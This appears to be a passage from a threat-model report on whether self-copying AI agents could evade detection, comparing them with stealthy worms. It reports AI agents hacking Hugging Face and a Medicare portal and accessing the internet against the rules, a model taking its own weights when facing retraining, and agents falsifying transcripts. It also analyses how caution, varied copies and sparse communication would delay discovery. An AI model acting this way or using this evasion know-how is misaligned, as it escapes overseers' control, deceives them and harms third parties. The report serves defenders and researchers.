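The record also lacks restrained worms that failed early, which biases it the other way. If a slow worm infects three computers and an administrator wipes them in the first week, nobody writes a report about it. An antivirus company may add a signature under a generic name, as Kaspersky did with Fanny, and never look at the file again. Many would also die out by chance before they spread. Including these failures would lower the average time hidden, and they may be far more common than the successes.

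The table is also skewed by what gets published. Security companies write long reports about programs that seem important, and evading detection for six years helps make a program seem important. The table therefore shows that some restrained worms have stayed hidden for much longer than a year, but it can't be used to estimate the odds that a new one will stay hidden for a year.

### Detection times today

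Detection of ordinary intrusions, in which attackers usually enter a network and move through it by hand, has improved over the past decade. Kutscher reports a median dwell time of 14 days for Mandiant's 2025 cases, about 90 percent below the 146 days that a digest of the report gives for 2015. The median rose from 11 days in 2024, but the share of intrusions that victims detected themselves also rose, from 43 percent to 52 percent.

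Careful intruders still stay hidden much longer. The 2025 median for espionage was 122 days, nearly nine times the overall median of 14. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median, from 11 days to 14, largely to intruders who stay on edge devices, such as the routers and VPN equipment that connect a network to the internet. Those devices typically don't produce the records that security teams use to detect intruders.

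*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google and Mandiant, describes the clearest example. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies have installed at American law firms, technology companies and other businesses. They placed it mainly on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines, where ordinary security software often can't run. It stayed undetected in victims' networks for 393 days on average. This is a mean, which a few very long intrusions could have raised, so it isn't directly comparable to Mandiant's medians.

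BRICKSTORM does not copy itself, yet its average stay in one network was longer than the whole time Stuxnet 1.x stayed hidden. An intruder in 2025 could therefore stay hidden for a year without any clever limit on spreading, by using machines that nobody monitored. This supports the idea that a lack of defenders matters at least as much as restraint, and it shows that weak detection persisted after 2010.

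The 393 days is the dwell time at individual victims, but the campaign as a whole is older. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports attacks on dozens of organisations going back at least three years. Yoder and colleagues saw no malware sample or control-server domain reused across victims, so the exact files and domains found in one investigation were little help in the next. Investigators could still search for the attackers' habits and for code the samples shared. In several cases the attackers had already removed BRICKSTORM from the live systems, and investigators found it in old backups.

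## What the record implies for an AI agent that copies itself cautiously

The spies behind BRICKSTORM used different files and domains for each victim, which takes skilled people. An AI agent that could break into computers might do the same work for every copy of itself. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a scenario in which agents that nobody controls acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown. The record of slow worms matters only if agents can copy themselves. By 2026 researchers had shown that some can, at least when the targets are easy.

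### Tests of self-replication

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To copy itself, an agent has to get those weights onto another computer, together with the software that runs the model and lets it use tools. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published RepliBench, which tests the necessary skills: obtaining resources, getting weights out of the computer that holds them, installing a copy, and keeping it running. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. The scoring is lenient because a task counts as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time reaches 50 percent. RepliBench also scored each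 skill separately, so a good result did not show that a model could carry out the whole sequence.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. In each run they put an agent on one machine and a deliberately flawed web application on another. They used a single prompt to tell the agent to break in, take the login details stored there, and install a working copy of a model with its supporting software. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

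| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own, which stay on their developers' servers. The 81 percent therefore measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 can break into a simple server and install a model there. It does not measure whether Claude could escape from Anthropic, its developer.

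Copies could also make further copies. Air and colleagues rented four machines on three continents and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine and copied itself there, and each new copy did the same to the next machine, using a different flaw each time. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

That was a demonstration, and the success rates suggest that most chains would be short. When Air and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B one step at a time, it succeeded in 19 percent of runs at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. With one attempt at each step, a chain would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. But an agent can try many targets. If it attacks m suitable machines and succeeds with a share s of them, its reproduction number is ms. At 6 percent, each copy has to find at least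 17 suitable machines to replace itself.

Suitable machines may be hard to find. Each test target had no defences and one simple flaw, which the prompt named. Real web applications rarely store login details for the whole server where an intruder can take them. A target also needs graphics processors (GPUs) powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such GPUs would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

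Models have since become much better at breaking in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route to compromise. But they ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, and nobody was defending the network, so the test did not measure whether an agent could get in unnoticed.

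In the Palisade tests, the agents copied models because a prompt told them to. Air and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether agents would do so on their own initiative. In one experiment, over half the tested models attempted to replicate when their assigned work came under pressure. In another, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5 percent. The UK institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts.

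### How long the agents of 2026 went unnoticed

In several 2026 incidents, agents reached computers they had no permission to use. None of the published accounts below describes an agent copying its own weights, so the incidents are evidence about how quickly people notice misbehaving agents, and only indirect evidence about replication.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
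| Hugging Face break-in | 8 July; break-in 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 19 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September to the agency, public by 24 September |
| Claude in a security test | January | August | 9 September |

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared server, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had impossible tasks, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

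OpenAI had launched all these agents itself. They took over servers at Hugging Face and used them to run commands and collect data, but OpenAI's account of the intrusion mentions no agent installing a copy of its model there. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, at most five days after it began. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

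But OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour much earlier. Agents began leaving one another notes on the server in mid-May, and around 26 May an internal team saw them doing this and accessing the internet, which was forbidden. On 27 June, responders investigating an alert found agents using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server, much as the Morris worm had overloaded computers in 1988, and the investigation found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

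The delay in May and June resembles the one with Fanny, which Kaspersky's products detected for years before anyone understood its importance. OpenAI's staff had the evidence but did not see how serious it was, and the leaders of its response team learned only later why the message board mattered.

On 19 July, agents from a different research model found a stored key and some code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's tests kept starting new agents, which could continue where earlier ones had stopped, so some of the effects of persistence occurred without any agent copying itself.

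The breach of the Medicare portal took much longer to notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates it to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics service and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, while reviewing billions of past runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident prompted this review.

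Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the breach on 11 September, when its staff read an email OpenAI had sent the day before. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's public announcement on 24 September. The public heard 97 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known for at least 43 of those days. The agent wrote one small test file to the server, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had set up continuing access. OpenAI later apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

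The longest known detection delay of the year was at Anthropic. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real system during a security test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a July search of about 141,000 transcripts found three similar incidents but missed this one because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Each of the four incidents involved a single instance of Claude, and Anthropic says that Claude never tried to hide what it had done.

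Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder behaviour, such as running commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and working around restrictions on data. None of its four categories involves self-copying. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and left out some details of each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems.

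It is hard to say whether a rogue agent would stay hidden for longer than these delays. The developers took up to seven months to find some incidents even though they had transcripts of everything their agents did, and nobody would have transcripts for an agent running on stolen computers. But developers had turned off some safeguards for these tests, and OpenAI says the monitoring on its public products would have caught the Hugging Face attack.

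The agents also made little effort to hide from people, though METR found that some OpenAI agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly thought the scoring system would read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. An agent that can alter its own record makes a later search less reliable, even if it only meant to pass a test.

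### What an agent can do that a worm cannot

The programmers who wrote the slow worms had to predict what their code would encounter. fast16 carried a fixed list of 18 security products, and Stuxnet 0.5 checked a plant's layout against a table. A capable agent could examine a computer it had never seen and judge whether the target was worth the risk. It could also notice that an administrator had begun to investigate, and leave.

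An agent can also change its plans. Stuxnet's attackers had no reliable way to recall the worm, and Flame's operators could adjust its spread only through servers that investigators eventually found. Each copy of an agent can make its own decisions, so in principle it needs no instructions from a central server.

An AI agent's copies might also resemble one another less than a worm's do. Shared code exposed both Gauss and Fanny. In the Palisade tests, agents moved the weights by different methods and arranged the files differently on each machine, without being asked to. A search rule written for one copy might therefore have missed another.

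However, the weights, which made up nearly all of each copy, were still the same. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores a way of reproducing that would change the weights too. A model writes the code that defines and trains a successor, along with the training material, and the successor is meant to do the same. The first experiments used models with 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), whereas Qwen3.6-27B has about 27 billion. A successor trained only to repeat this cycle is no use as an agent. One that could do everything its parent does would have to learn everything its parent has learned, which would take far more computing than copying a file.

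These advantages all depend on the agent having good judgement, and the incidents of 2026 give little reason to assume it would. The July agents overloaded the server they depended on and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. But they were trying to pass a test, and an agent trying to stay hidden might behave differently.

### What each copy needs

A dormant worm needs only a little disk space, but an agent has to run a large model to think, and it can use judgement and adapt only while that model is running.

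Running a model costs money. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for the single processor that Qwen3.6-27B needs. There are about 730 hours in a month, so one copy running all the time costs

730 × $1 to 730 × $2, or about $730 to $1,460 a month

Ten copies would cost about $88,000 to $175,000 a year. The larger Qwen3.5-122B needs two better processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour, four to five times as much. An agent that rents computers has to earn or steal this money, and both the payments and the rental accounts leave records. If it takes over somebody else's GPU servers, it competes with the owner's work for expensive equipment that the owner has reason to monitor. If it uses a commercial model over the internet, it needs much less hardware, but the company that runs the model receives every request and can cut off access.

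The weights are also large. Those of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 6,000 times the size of Flame. An agent cannot fit a model that size onto the routers and VPN appliances where BRICKSTORM stayed unnoticed for more than a year. Like Stuxnet 0.5, the agent can infect only a small population of machines, but these are expensive servers, whereas Stuxnet 0.5 infected ordinary engineering computers.

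Copies that share money, divide up work or avoid attacking the same target also have to communicate. On Hugging Face's servers, the July agents installed a small control program that checked for new instructions every five seconds, or about 17,000 times a day. A cautious agent could communicate far less often, but its copies would then coordinate less well.

An agent inside an AI company might avoid some of these difficulties, because it would already have GPUs and many legitimate agents around it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of such "rogue deployments", in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. But an AI company also holds the logs and can switch the machines off, as OpenAI did in July.

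### Why a cautious agent cannot easily stay small

Stuxnet and fast16 were expendable because their makers wanted to damage centrifuges or mislead weapons engineers, and had little use for a worm once it had done that. They would lose almost nothing by giving it a kill date. A kill date would defeat the purpose of an agent that wants to keep existing or to gain more influence.

Not every rogue agent would want to last. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, which is a finite task, like falsifying a simulation. An agent with such a goal might accept an end date or stop when it had finished. The record of restrained worms applies better to that kind of agent than to one that wants to last.

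An agent that wants to last could try to keep a small, steady number of copies. But copies will disappear as owners repair, reset or replace computers, and the survivors have to make up the losses. If the copies do not coordinate, the branching process that Sellke and colleagues used for worms applies, and the population is certain to die out eventually if each copy leaves an average of one successor or fewer. If the average is one and the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, ten copies have only about an 18 percent chance of leaving any descendants after 100 generations.

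The agent therefore has to keep R above 1 to survive without coordination, at least while there are few copies. A population with R above 1 tends to grow. The agent could instead hold its numbers steady by counting its copies and replacing only those it loses, as Flame's operators did, but then the copies have to communicate.

Every copy also has to stay restrained. Suppose there are 100 copies, and 99 don't multiply but one starts doubling every month because of an error or a changed goal. After seven months, that copy's line has 128 members, more than the other 99 combined. Investigators who discovered that line could then find the careful copies too, just as the aggressive later versions of Stuxnet led investigators to version 0.5.

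### The exposure model at two levels of risk

In the exposure model, the chance that a program is still hidden is e^(−hE), where h is the chance that one copy exposes it in a month and E is the total number of copy-months. Nobody has measured h for a rogue agent. Using the earlier value for a quiet worm, 1 in 10,000, would assume that running a large model adds no risk of exposure. A value of 1 in 100 is about three times the rate that Duqu's record suggests, since Duqu was exposed after some 300 machine-months.

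The time to even odds of discovery is then as follows. The last two rows start with a single copy.

| Population | h = 1 in 10,000 | h = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies, no growth | 58 years | 7 months |
| 100 copies, no growth | 5.8 years | 3 weeks |
| Doubling every six months | 4.8 years, at 800 copies | 19 months, at 9 copies |
| Doubling every month | 12 months, at 4,800 copies | 5.6 months, at 49 copies |

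If the number of copies stays constant, reducing each copy's risk of discovery a hundredfold makes the wait before discovery a hundred times as long. When the population doubles every month, the same reduction delays discovery by less than seven months, because by then there are almost a hundred times as many copies. An agent that wants to grow therefore can't rely on caution for long, though an agent content with ten copies might be able to.

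Copies are also more likely to stay hidden if their task is finite. Ten copies that work for one year and then erase themselves add up to 120 copy-months. The chance that none of them exposes itself is 30 percent at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower risk. If the ten copies stay for ten years, the chances fall to about 1 in 160,000 and 89 percent.

The 58 years in the table is not a realistic forecast. It assumes h stays the same for decades, but in that time detection improves and defenders replace the computers. It also treats the copies as independent, although ten copies with the same weights and habits may all make the same mistake.

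The model also leaves out factors that would help the agent. Once Stuxnet was discovered, defenders had a sample that worked the same way everywhere, whereas an agent might move or change its methods when it learned it had been found. The model gives the chance that people learn of the agent, not the chance that they remove it. As with fast16 and Fanny, somebody still has to understand what they have found, though AI models such as Sol can now help.

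### Whether a hidden population could last

METR judged in 2024 that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of rogue agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of the threat model. Air and colleagues similarly argue that once agents spread beyond the computers they started on, "there is no single off switch", and defenders have to disable every copy.

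Air and colleagues also point out that their agents made a copy in 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. This is a reason to worry about containing an outbreak, but it is weak evidence that one would stay hidden. Code Red spread at about the same rate, one or two copies an hour, and people noticed it within hours. A cautious agent would have to copy itself much more slowly.

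The incidents of 2026 have made some researchers more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

The main reason for doubt is computing power. *Algorithmic perfection*, from the forum LessWrong, describes a hopeful case in which the abilities needed for rogue replication require a large model. A model small enough to spread widely would then be far from able to do the week-long tasks that METR reportedly considers necessary, and a model that could do them would need much more computing power for every step. The text also cites work suggesting that better AI may not give attackers a lasting advantage over defenders.

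This argument is plausible today but may weaken. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 in the Palisade tests, and according to Air and colleagues it already runs on consumer-grade hardware. However, breaking into a simple server and installing a model takes hours at most. Earning money, replacing lost copies and avoiding investigators for years is much harder, and neither RepliBench nor the Palisade experiments tested anything that long.

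Developers' policies are weak evidence for or against the idea that a hidden population of agents could last. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication a smaller role in their safety frameworks, and METR decided not to prioritise a specific test threshold for it. METR considered general autonomy and the ability to adapt more important to measure, which is compatible with thinking that a hidden population could last.

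The Fanny worm shows that thousands of infected computers can go unexplained for years if nobody thinks the program is important. But no worm in the record had to pay for its computers or keep a large model running, and none of those that stayed hidden for more than five years was still trying to grow at the end. On present evidence, a few copies of an AI agent with a limited task could plausibly stay hidden for months or years, but a population that keeps growing in secret for many years seems much less likely.

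### What defenders could observe

Air and colleagues list four signs of a self-replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual use of GPUs, new programs for running models, and network scanning. All four also occur in ordinary AI work, so a single large download is weak evidence. The owner of a GPU server can more narrowly check whether each model running on it belongs to somebody. An unexplained model server is suspicious even if its files match no known signature.

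Slow activity is easier to detect when it is measured over a longer period. A monthly count of contacts would catch scanning worms that an hourly count might miss, and monthly totals of processor time, outgoing data and cloud bills should help in the same way. A copy of the agent that runs all the time uses about 730 hours of processor time a month, however few computers it contacts.

Different organisations hold different parts of the evidence. Cloud companies have payment and account records, companies that sell access to models have the requests sent to those models, and platforms such as Hugging Face know who downloads model weights. Hugging Face and OpenAI established that they were investigating the same attack only when they compared the stolen login details each had found. An agent that looks like a minor fault to each of several organisations could be much easier to recognise if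 they shared their findings.

Developers can also monitor their own agents as they work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a system covers only agents that run where the developer has installed it, and an alert helps only if someone takes it seriously, which did not happen at OpenAI on 27 June.

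Old records are also worth searching again, though a search can find only what somebody has kept. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. Few organisations could have done this by hand. A review of stored runs also uncovered the Medicare breach, and a search through old files uncovered fast16.
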